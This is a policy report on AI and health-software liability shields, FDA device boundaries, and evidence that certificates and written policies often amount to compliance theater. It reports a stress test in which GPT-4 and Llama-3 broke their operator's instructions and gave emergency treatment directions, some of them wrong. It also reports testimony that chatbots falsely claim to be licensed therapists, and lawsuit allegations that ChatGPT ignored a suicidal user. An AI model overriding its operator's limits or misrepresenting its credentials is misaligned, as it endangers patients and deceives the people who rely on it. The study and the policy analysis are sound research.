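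4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program reads a hospital patient's symptoms and recent prescriptions, suggests three antibiotics to the doctor, and shows the guideline supporting each one. It can meet all four criteria. If the program also analyzes the patient's chest X-ray, it fails the first criterion and becomes a device. It fails the third if it gives its advice to the patient.

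The third criterion keeps public chatbots from using this exclusion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Congress was relying on a trained person to catch the software's mistakes, and the proposed RISE Act would apply the same idea to a shield from lawsuits.

It is uncertain how many errors the trained person catches. Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend for doctors to be able to review the basis for a suggestion, but a busy doctor may accept the suggestion without looking at the evidence. The FDA calls this tendency automation bias and says it grows when a decision is urgent, so the agency treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the fourth criterion. For other software, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and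 tested the algorithm. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the explanation, but it doesn't ask them to measure how often doctors check the evidence.

### The 2022 guidance and its revision

Congress didn't say what counts as a recommendation, so the FDA had to decide. Its 2022 guidance treated software that offered a list of options as supporting the doctor's judgment, and software that offered a single answer as directing the doctor. It also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function.

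According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics argued that this forced developers to build artificial choice into their tools even where medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. A developer could satisfy the FDA by adding two inferior drugs to the screen. This is a law firm's summary of industry complaints, and it doesn't show how many developers did so. But adding options would have been far cheaper than an FDA review, and listing inferior options improves patient safety only if it prompts the doctor to think.

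On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance without asking for public comment, and it issued another version on January 29. The agency still holds that software giving a single specific answer fails the third criterion, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA could have reinterpreted the criterion instead. Because the agency only chose not to enforce the rules, it can still change its mind, which makes the protection less secure for developers.

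The new boundary also gives developers a reason to redesign software to avoid review. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can now escape enforcement. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say where the line falls between those two cases, so a developer might escape review just by lengthening the prediction window. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. The 24-hour limit does have a medical reason, because a doctor has less time to question an urgent warning.

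### Staying a wellness product

Companies that sell directly to the public rely mostly on a separate boundary for wellness products. The Cures Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes this exclusion, which only Congress can repeal, from the FDA's policy of not enforcing device rules against other low-risk wellness products.

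The same program's legal status can depend on a few words in its maker's claims. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may claim that its software helps people manage stress. It may also claim that software tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", provided it presents this as part of a healthy lifestyle. If the company claims that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder, the product leaves the safe category.

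The product must also be low risk, but the FDA's examples of risk are mostly physical. The agency asks whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. These questions barely cover the danger of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager. The FDA could still decide that such a chatbot needs specific controls, and it warns that a product isn't shown to be safe or effective just because the policy covers it.

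Parts of the policy may discourage useful warnings. The policy lets a wellness product tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but doesn't let it name a disease or call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. The FDA wrote the passage with blood-pressure watches in mind. If it applied the same rule to chatbots, a chatbot that told a user her symptoms sounded like severe depression would be at more risk of being classified as a medical device than one that vaguely suggested a checkup.

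The FDA has also moved the boundary. In 2025 it warned the wearables company WHOOP that a blood-pressure feature was inherently medical, whatever WHOOP called it. The 2026 policy reversed that position for sensors that stay outside the body, provided that companies validate any values resembling clinical ones and meet other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise such companies, recall that small, cautious firms used to ask the FDA about features that large technology companies were already selling, and learned that their own versions were devices. An informal boundary like this favors companies with the resources to launch a feature first and dispute its legal status later.

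Nobody has good figures on how many people wellness products have hurt, partly because the FDA's policy exempts their makers from reporting injuries as well as from review before sale. A conditional shield could have the same defect if it exempted companies from the reports that would show whether its conditions were working.

### Disclaimers and mental health apps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments. Users can upload their medical records, but OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece by two student authors, argues that this disclaimer shouldn't determine whether the product is legally a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from what the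 company knows about its customers, and OpenAI knows that people bring it health questions.

The students go further and treat a lack of guardrails against diagnosis as evidence that OpenAI intends its chatbot to diagnose. That standard would make almost any general chatbot a medical device. It would also give companies a reason to refuse all medical questions, including the many a chatbot could answer safely. But the students are right that a disclaimer changes very little for someone with a lingering cough who wants to avoid paying for a doctor.

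Mental health apps have the same problem. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) includes testimony from Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who described a gray area of products that companies market as something else but customers use as mental health tools. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, objected that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Two university researchers said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

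Thomas Hull called Ash, a psychology-focused chatbot from Slingshot AI that supports people with stress and relationship problems, a low-risk wellness product. He said the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should pair it with professional care. These disclosures don't show how Ash responds when a user who came for help with stress becomes suicidal, though Hull may be right that it helps people who have nobody else to talk to.

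The boundary can also penalize companies that seek FDA authorization. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder told the health news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting authorized. General chatbots that never sought authorization stayed available. Woebot's account is one company's explanation of its own failure, and the hearing provided testimony rather than measurements, so neither shows how common such decisions are.

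### Can instructions keep a chatbot outside the boundary?

A developer can write a disclaimer quickly, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep those answers within the limits for non-device software. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, and told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorization, used in a doctor's office. The instructions allowed the model to support a professional's judgment but not replace it. In particular, it was not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency.

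Each model then received three requests, the first about preventive care, the second about an emergency, and the third a plea from a user claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers wrote five scenarios, with emergencies such as cardiac arrest and opioid overdose, and ran each five times. They repeated the test after adding 48 examples of device and non-device advice from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The table shows how many of 25 final answers gave device-like advice.

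| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency | 25 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Plea from the "intern" | 20 | 17 | 9 | 19 |

The models followed the rules in easy cases, but in an emergency GPT-4 broke them every time, even though the user didn't try to trick it. The 48 examples made no overall difference. A developer in 2024 therefore couldn't reliably stay outside the boundary by pasting the FDA's criteria into a prompt. Newer models probably follow instructions better. Weissman and colleagues also didn't try other ways of constraining the models, and neither company sold its model for this use.

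The advice that broke the rules was often the right advice. Some of it was to give naloxone for an opioid overdose or epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, which bystanders can do. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own sample answers, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an overdose, an allergic reaction and a stroke. Aspirin treats neither of the first two and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. But a stricter boundary wouldn't have separated the good advice from the bad, because the FDA's criteria classify an answer by how specific and urgent it is. A liability shield with the same condition would reward withholding the naloxone advice.

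### What the FDA's advisers said

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on November 6, 2025. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The chair said at the start that the meeting wasn't about broadly available tools, so the advisers mostly discussed a hypothetical product rather than the chatbots people already use.

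The hypothetical product was a therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The advisers thought it could reach people who can't get a therapist or won't see one. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, make up advice, or behave differently after updates. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted a doctor to examine patients before prescribing, a plan for worsening symptoms, and perhaps a single button for reaching emergency help.

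The advisers also asked for trials that use stronger comparisons and that measure how well patients function in daily life and how often a chatbot misses danger signs. Many studies compare an app with a waiting list, which can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of getting any attention. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the advisers that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had produced strong improvements in a randomized trial. That trial also used a waiting list, and staff monitored every message, so it doesn't show how safe Therabot would be without monitoring.

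The advisers were much more doubtful about selling such a chatbot over the counter. They would consider it only for mild depression that a professional had already diagnosed. They thought current systems couldn't reliably diagnose people on their own, because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal intent. They were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by children or adolescents.

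Several exchanges concerned safeguards that do little in practice. One adviser asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few humans. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counselors step in when its app detects a risk of harm, answered that rules should require enough people for the number of users. Another adviser, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminding people they are talking to software could overcome their tendency to trust it. All twelve state companion-chatbot laws require such a disclosure.

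Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that once the FDA authorizes a therapy chatbot, its maker may use the authorization as a defense against lawsuits when users are harmed. Whether that defense would work depends on the route to authorization. After 510(k) clearance, *Lohr* would leave most claims open. Zuckerman wanted the FDA to require randomized trials through either premarket approval or the De Novo route. The choice matters because premarket approval would demand the best evidence before sale, but under *Riegel* it would also bar most claims by users if that evidence turned out to be incomplete.

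The committee only advises the FDA, which then moved toward less oversight. Hull had asked the committee to affirm that generative AI wellness products can stay low risk. The FDA's January 2026 wellness policy doesn't mention chatbots and neither confirms nor rejects his view, so a company like Slingshot can keep relying on the permitted claims about stress.

### A safe harbor for doctors who follow guidelines

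A safe harbor proposed for doctors would give them a defense against a malpractice suit over a treatment if they had followed an approved guideline for it. Supporters expect doctors to follow good guidelines more often and to order fewer of the needless tests they now order for fear of being sued.

Kachalia, Little, Isavoran and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009. They found that a safe harbor law would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them, or about three claims. The review couldn't show how the law might change doctors' behavior, because the doctors had treated these patients without any promise of protection.

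The possible benefit to patients looks larger. KevinMD (2014), a blog for physicians, reports that doctors could have avoided 41 of the injuries by following guidelines. It counts over 900 claims rather than 266, so the share of claims involving these avoidable injuries could be about 15% or closer to 4%. The estimated benefit assumes that the safe harbor would persuade doctors to follow the guidelines, and there is little evidence that it would. Maine tried a version in the 1990s, and the few state programs of this kind faded without a visible effect on claims.

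The effect on lawsuits was small mainly because guidelines seldom cover what the patient is suing over. A guideline may specify which drug to prescribe, while the patient complains that nobody read the test result. A chatbot shield limited to claims about a crisis protocol could be equally narrow. The Habib family complains both that ChatGPT failed to respond to a suicidal message, which a protocol would cover, and that it romanticized the deaths of philosophers, which a protocol probably wouldn't. A legislature could avoid this by extending the shield to every claim about the conversation, but that would also protect a company for conduct the protocol never addressed.

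Courts may create a milder version of the safe harbor without new laws. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, recently adopted a provision on malpractice. It allows but doesn't require a jury to find that a doctor met an acceptable standard of care based solely on compliance with an authoritative guideline. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* answers two critics, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, who say that existing cases don't support the provision and that it is unfair because patients can't use a doctor's violation of a guideline in the same way.

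### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a different kind of condition, in which physicians supervise an AI system less closely as it treats more patients. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

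Utah has already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. It also offers makers of mental health chatbots a legal defense if they file and follow a safety policy. Nolla's prescribing pilot relaxes the doctor's usual role, but nothing in its reported terms protects Nolla from a patient's lawsuit. Utah also can't waive the FDA's rules on software that advises patients.

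Reviewing real decisions is a much better check than reading a filed policy, but a small sample can miss rare errors. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, by the usual statistical standard. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing.

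The same schedule would be a poor fit for a mental health chatbot. If one conversation in 1,000 involved someone in immediate danger, there would be about a 60% chance that the first 500 conversations included no such person. The chatbot would then move to lighter supervision without having faced a crisis. Two MIT speakers at the FDA meeting proposed testing chatbots with simulated users in crisis, as they already do, and urged the FDA to make companies give independent researchers the access to do the same.

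## Do certificates and written policies change conduct?

Testing a chatbot on simulated users in crisis takes time, expertise and money. Most proposals for AI liability shields would require something cheaper, such as a certificate, a written policy, a training program or a company's report on itself. Companies in other industries have produced all of these for decades, often to get or keep some legal protection, so researchers can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

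Compliance theater means meeting a rule's checkable formalities without reducing the harm the rule targets. Cox, which didn't enforce its policy on repeat infringers, was a clear example. One company's emails can't show how common this is. In the studies that try to measure it, certificates and policies weren't assigned at random, so any difference in a certified company's behavior could come from the certificate or from the kind of company that applies for one.

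### A privacy seal that attracted bad websites

In the late 1990s, American websites began to display privacy seals, logos from private organizations that certify a site's practices. The companies behind the best-known seal, TRUSTe, preferred it to the privacy rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening to write. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

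Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

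| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman also ran the comparison on those sites alone. The estimated gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

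A seal should make a visitor more confident only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. In these data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site that makes its money from junk mail needs to persuade strangers to give it their addresses. A careful certifier would reject the junk mail site or make it change its business, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of themselves, and the sites paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. After 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003, it had not required any member to change anything.

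TRUSTe's members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a worthless seal, and companies should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this can take years if the first members are reputable and users learn slowly. The membership lists fit that explanation. None of the 28 sites that were TRUSTe members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. (The 5.4% figure covers only members popular enough to be in the main comparison.) Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so inferring a trend means assuming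 that the older sites hadn't changed.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a bad site that improves a little to get a seal may still be worse than the average site that never applied. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide for visitors, but not that certification made sites worse or failed to make them better. SiteAdvisor's tests also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a member to send its users hundreds of emails a week.

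BBBOnLine's results looked better, and Edelman credits its detailed reviews. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. But the result depends on only three bad sites, and the difference from uncertified sites isn't statistically significant. In the comparison of sites with forms or downloads, the printed estimate points in the opposite direction, though this may be a misprint. BBBOnLine was slow, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually closed the program to new applicants. Its fees were similar to TRUSTe's, so a company could get TRUSTe's easier seal for about the same price.

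A liability shield is worth most to the companies that expect the most lawsuits, so it could attract companies in the same way as the TRUSTe seal. Whether that is a problem depends on how well someone checks the applicants.

### Certified children's apps

Unlike TRUSTe's seal, certification under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives a company formal legal protection. This 1998 law requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. It also allows private organizations to run safe harbor programs with their own rules, which the FTC approves if they protect children at least as well as the federal rule does. A company that follows the approved rules counts as complying with the law, and the program usually handles any discipline. Parents can't sue under COPPA, so the protection is against regulators.

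Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, ran 5,855 of the most popular free Android apps for children and recorded how the apps handled personal data. A majority were potentially breaking the law, mainly because of other companies' code. Developers often add ready-made packages for advertising or for tracking how people use an app, and these can collect data about a child. Many of the packages had settings to limit this collection, but developers often didn't use them properly. A developer who made this mistake could answer a certifier's questionnaire honestly and still be wrong about what the app does.

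The researchers also examined 237 apps that safe harbor programs had certified. *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* (Nazerian, 2018) reports that they found little difference between these and the uncertified apps, and that some of the certified apps' security lapses may have been worse.

This is a correlation too, so the certified apps might have been even worse without certification. Software that detects an app sending data also can't always establish that the app broke the law. But the comparison matters for a shield even if certification did improve the apps, because COPPA treats members of these programs as meeting the legal standard, and an improved app can still fall short of it.

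Regulators have acted against weak certifiers, but slowly. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 over claims that it had failed to check children's websites properly for trackers. The FTC first removed an organization from its list of approved children's privacy programs in 2021, about twenty years after approving the earliest ones. It removed Aristotle International after FTC staff raised concerns that the organization wasn't monitoring its members well enough. The FTC's 2025 revision of the children's privacy rule requires programs to publish lists of their members, which should make it easier to repeat Reyes and colleagues' comparison.

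### Harassment policies as a legal defense

American employers can use their own policies and complaint procedures as a defense when an employee sues over a supervisor's sexual harassment. The Supreme Court created this defense in 1998 in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Under *Ellerth*, the employer must prove both that it was reasonably careful to head off harassment and to deal promptly with any that occurred, and that the employee had no good reason for not using its procedures (Werner 1999). The defense isn't available if the supervisor fired or demoted the victim.

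Warshawsky points out that, under the second requirement, the defense fails if the employee reports the harassment properly. The employer's position is therefore best when nobody complains. In one survey of federal workers that Dobbin and Kalev cite, 66% of those who complained about mistreatment faced retaliation. A complaint procedure that people are afraid to use can thus help an employer in court, unless the judge accepts that the fear was reasonable.

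The defense can also end a case before trial. Luanne Walton sued the drug company Ortho-McNeil over harassment by her supervisor. The trial judge thought there was enough evidence of harassment for a jury to consider, but ruled for the company because of the defense. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling in 2003.

The Court was mostly rewarding what employers already did. By 1997, according to Kalev (2020), 95% of American companies had grievance procedures and 75% had mandatory training. Most of the effect of these programs therefore predates the defense, so studying that effect tests whether the programs worked rather than whether the shield did.

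Harassment is hard to measure, partly because training teaches people to recognize and report it. Surveys of federal workers avoided this problem by asking about six specific behaviors. In 1980, when training was almost unknown, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one in the previous two years. The figure was still 42% in 1987, when three-quarters of workers had completed training, and 44% in 1994. The surveys show no sign that training reduced harassment, though something else might have increased it in those years and hidden a benefit.

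*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) measures the programs' effects indirectly. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so a program that works should raise the number of women who stay and become managers. Dobbin and Kalev asked 805 private employers when they had introduced each program between 1971 and 2002, and matched the answers with federal records of each workplace's managers.

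| Program | Average change in women managers afterwards | Where the effect was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Asian-American women; no clear change for other groups | Fewer black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in workplaces with the fewest women managers |
| Training for managers | More white, black and Asian-American women | 16% more white women where women managers were rarest; 14–16% more black, Hispanic and Asian-American women where they were most common |
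| Training for all employees | Fewer white women; no clear change for other groups | Fewer white women in workplaces with the most women managers |

Dobbin and Kalev think the two kinds of training have different effects because of what they teach. Training for managers treats them as the victims' allies and shows them how to notice trouble and step in. Training for employees usually lists forbidden behavior and treats the audience as suspects, which can provoke a backlash among men. A law that required "training" without specifying the kind would reward both equally.

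This is stronger evidence than the TRUSTe comparison because it follows the same workplaces before and after they introduced a program, which removes the effect of any constant difference between employers. It still isn't an experiment, and an employer might introduce a grievance procedure after a scandal, just as women were leaving anyway. The analysis also divides the workplaces into four groups and the women into four, which gives 48 estimates for the three programs. Two or three would look significant by chance, although Dobbin and Kalev had earlier research behind most of their predictions. The result for grievance procedures is weaker than the abstract implies, since the average decline was clear for only one group of women. It is safer to conclude that grievance procedures brought no general improvement. The procedures worked no better when employers added training for managers.

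### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe) developed a theory of why courts accept such programs. Discrimination law is vague about what employers must do, so they create offices, policies and procedures to show they take the law seriously. Lawyers and managers come to associate these with good employers, and the programs spread. Judges, many of whom once represented or helped run large organizations, begin to treat a program's existence as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate. That gives other employers a reason to adopt the same program whether or not it works. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this process legal endogeneity because the companies that a law regulates help decide what it means.

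*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested the last part of the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated the employer's policies and procedures. A judge counted as deferring to a policy if they used it as evidence for the employer without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

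*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an extreme example. The employer's harassment policy told employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The plaintiff testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use the complaint procedure. The judge acknowledged the policy's flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

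Deference became more common over the period. In trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, it rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Most of this rise came before the *Faragher* and *Ellerth* defense. Edelman and colleagues also found that judges deferred more often in intentional discrimination cases than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had made policies relevant. Judges had therefore created an informal liability shield that no legislature had asked for.

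Employees did much worse when judges deferred to an employer's policy without examining it. Employees won at least something in 43% of all the opinions. By the study's estimates, an employee with a 43% chance of winning something would have about a 20% chance if the judge deferred to one policy, and about 19% if the judge examined the policy and approved it. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as an approved one. If the judge examined the policy and found it inadequate, the employee almost always won something.

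Krieger and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove deference decided the cases. A judge who had already decided to rule for the employer might have mentioned its policy to make the opinion more persuasive. They doubt that this explains everything, because the link was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees. It also held when judges were deciding whether to end a case without trial, when the law forbids them to draw inferences in the employer's favor. Some of the unexamined policies may still have been good, and those employers may have deserved to win. But employers read the opinions too, and when they see companies repeatedly win with untested policies, they learn that an untested policy is enough, whatever the judges' real reasons were.

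Official guidance on what a good policy contains helps only if courts follow it and agencies keep it in force. The judge in *Leopold* dismissed guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as nonbinding. In January 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 2024 harassment guidance by a vote of 2 to 1. Day Pitney's *EEOC Rescinds Its 2024 Harassment Guidance* (2026) notes that employers still have the same legal duties but have lost an important reference for meeting them.

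*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Lauren Edelman's book on the theory, raises the question of when symbolic programs might be effective after all. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite partly answers this. Federal contractors that agreed to specific goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and were held accountable for the results, ended up with more of them in management. Diversity training and networking programs did little to increase their numbers.

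### Where self-policing worked

The best evidence that a company's promise to police itself can change its conduct comes from environmental law. Under the Audit Policy that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995, a company that finds its own violation can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. It must report the violation promptly, fix it and take steps to prevent another. It must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, repeat violations, and those the government had already found.

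This is a conditional shield, but the company has to admit to a particular failure and correct it, not just submit a filing. The protection covers only that failure, so the company has no immunity for later conduct.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They treated a plant's use of the policy as a promise to police itself and asked which plants kept it. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

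Inspections helped, but explicit threats didn't. To explain this, Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can either support or undermine managers' own sense that they ought to obey the law. Frequent inspections remind managers of their duties and make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise. A direct threat can lead managers to make a promise only to make the threat go away. A simpler explanation is that the plants regulators threatened were less willing to change in the first place. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, because regulators don't choose at random which plants to inspect or threaten.

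The finding about poor compliers suggests that a voluntary program is unlikely to reform the worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

Their other work on the program found that plants were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection, and that the plants that did so improved afterwards. Regulators then inspected those plants less. Fewer inspections save money and may be a fair reward, but they also weaken the pressure that seems to make these promises credible. A legislature that offered chatbot companies fewer inspections in return for filing a safety policy would have the same problem, except that no agency regularly inspects chatbots now.

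Customers can sometimes do the inspecting. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese companies with certificates from ISO, the international standards body. All had promised to follow written procedures, but they tended to follow them more closely when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. This too is a correlation, since demanding customers may seek out careful suppliers. Customer monitoring would also be hard to reproduce with chatbots, because a parent usually can't see a teenager's conversations with a companion app the way a manufacturer can visit its supplier's factory.

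### Cybersecurity safe harbors

Ohio's Data Protection Act (2018) is close in form to what legislators have in mind for AI. It gives a company an affirmative defense against tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the company must create, maintain and comply with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. No official has to approve the program beforehand. The company has to prove in court that it followed the program, so a document that nobody used shouldn't be enough. But the harassment cases show how a court might accept one anyway.

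Utah adopted a similar defense in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages. A 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee went further in 2024 and barred class actions over data breaches unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, without requiring a security program in return.

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these laws improved security. Ohio's experience therefore can't settle whether a written-program defense works or only leads companies to comply on paper. Counting breaches before and after the law would be a poor test, because a company with better security may detect and report more of them. Large companies also face lawsuits in many states, so one state's defense may hardly affect their decisions.

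A better test would compare small, single-state companies in Ohio with those in neighboring states, before and after 2018. Researchers could check archived scans of the companies' public-facing systems for known flaws that hadn't been fixed, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites. Tennessee would be a useful second comparison because its companies received protection without having to write a program.

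## Which shields have been enacted or proposed for AI?

Since 2025, American legislators have proposed several conditional shields for AI companies. The broad ones have either stalled or lost most of their protections before passing. None of the enacted laws in this table would stop the Habib family's suit against OpenAI.

| Measure | Who it protects | From which claims | Condition | Main exceptions | Status |
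|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct | File a safety policy and follow it | Every other claim, including injury | In force since May 7, 2025 |
| California SB 813, first version | Anyone sued over a certified AI system | Personal injury and property damage (affirmative defense) | A private body had certified the system | Intentional misconduct | Amended in May 2025 |
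| California SB 813, second version | Developers of certified systems | The same claims (rebuttable presumption of care) | The same | Plaintiff offers contrary evidence | Stalled in 2025 |
| California SB 813, as signed | Nobody in particular | None, but an audit counts as evidence | An audit under a recognized standard | Not applicable | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Developers of AI that licensed professionals use | Errors in professional work | Publish technical documents and keep them current | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud | Sent to a Senate committee in June 2025 |
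| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the most powerful models | Mass casualties, or property damage of $1 billion | Publish a safety protocol and a report | Intentional or reckless harm | Sent back to committee on May 22, 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | State enforcement of the same act | Find the violation through testing or review | Private lawsuits | In force since January 1, 2026 |

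### Utah's defense for mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, covers chatbots that talk with users much as a therapist would. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The definition excludes scripted meditation apps. ChatGPT's status is debatable, since OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist but many people use it as one.

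Part of the law is mandatory. Suppliers can't sell what users tell the chatbot or use that information to target advertising, and they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The state can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation.

The affirmative defense is optional. A supplier that wants it must write a policy stating what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do. The policy must also describe how the supplier:

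- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- develops and monitors it in line with clinical best practices
- tests it before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no more risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
- identifies foreseeable harms and acts to prevent or reduce them
- lets users report harmful conversations
- assesses and responds to risks of harm, in real time if somebody is in acute physical danger
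- arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy, which may be internal
- gives users safety instructions and makes sure they understand that the chatbot is an AI, what it is for and what its limits are
- puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit
- prevents discriminatory treatment
- follows federal health privacy rules and the law's own consumer protections.

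The supplier files this policy with the state's professional licensing division and pays a fee. It must also keep records of the models and training data it used, how it shares user data, and its safety work. For the defense to succeed, the supplier must prove that it was following the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

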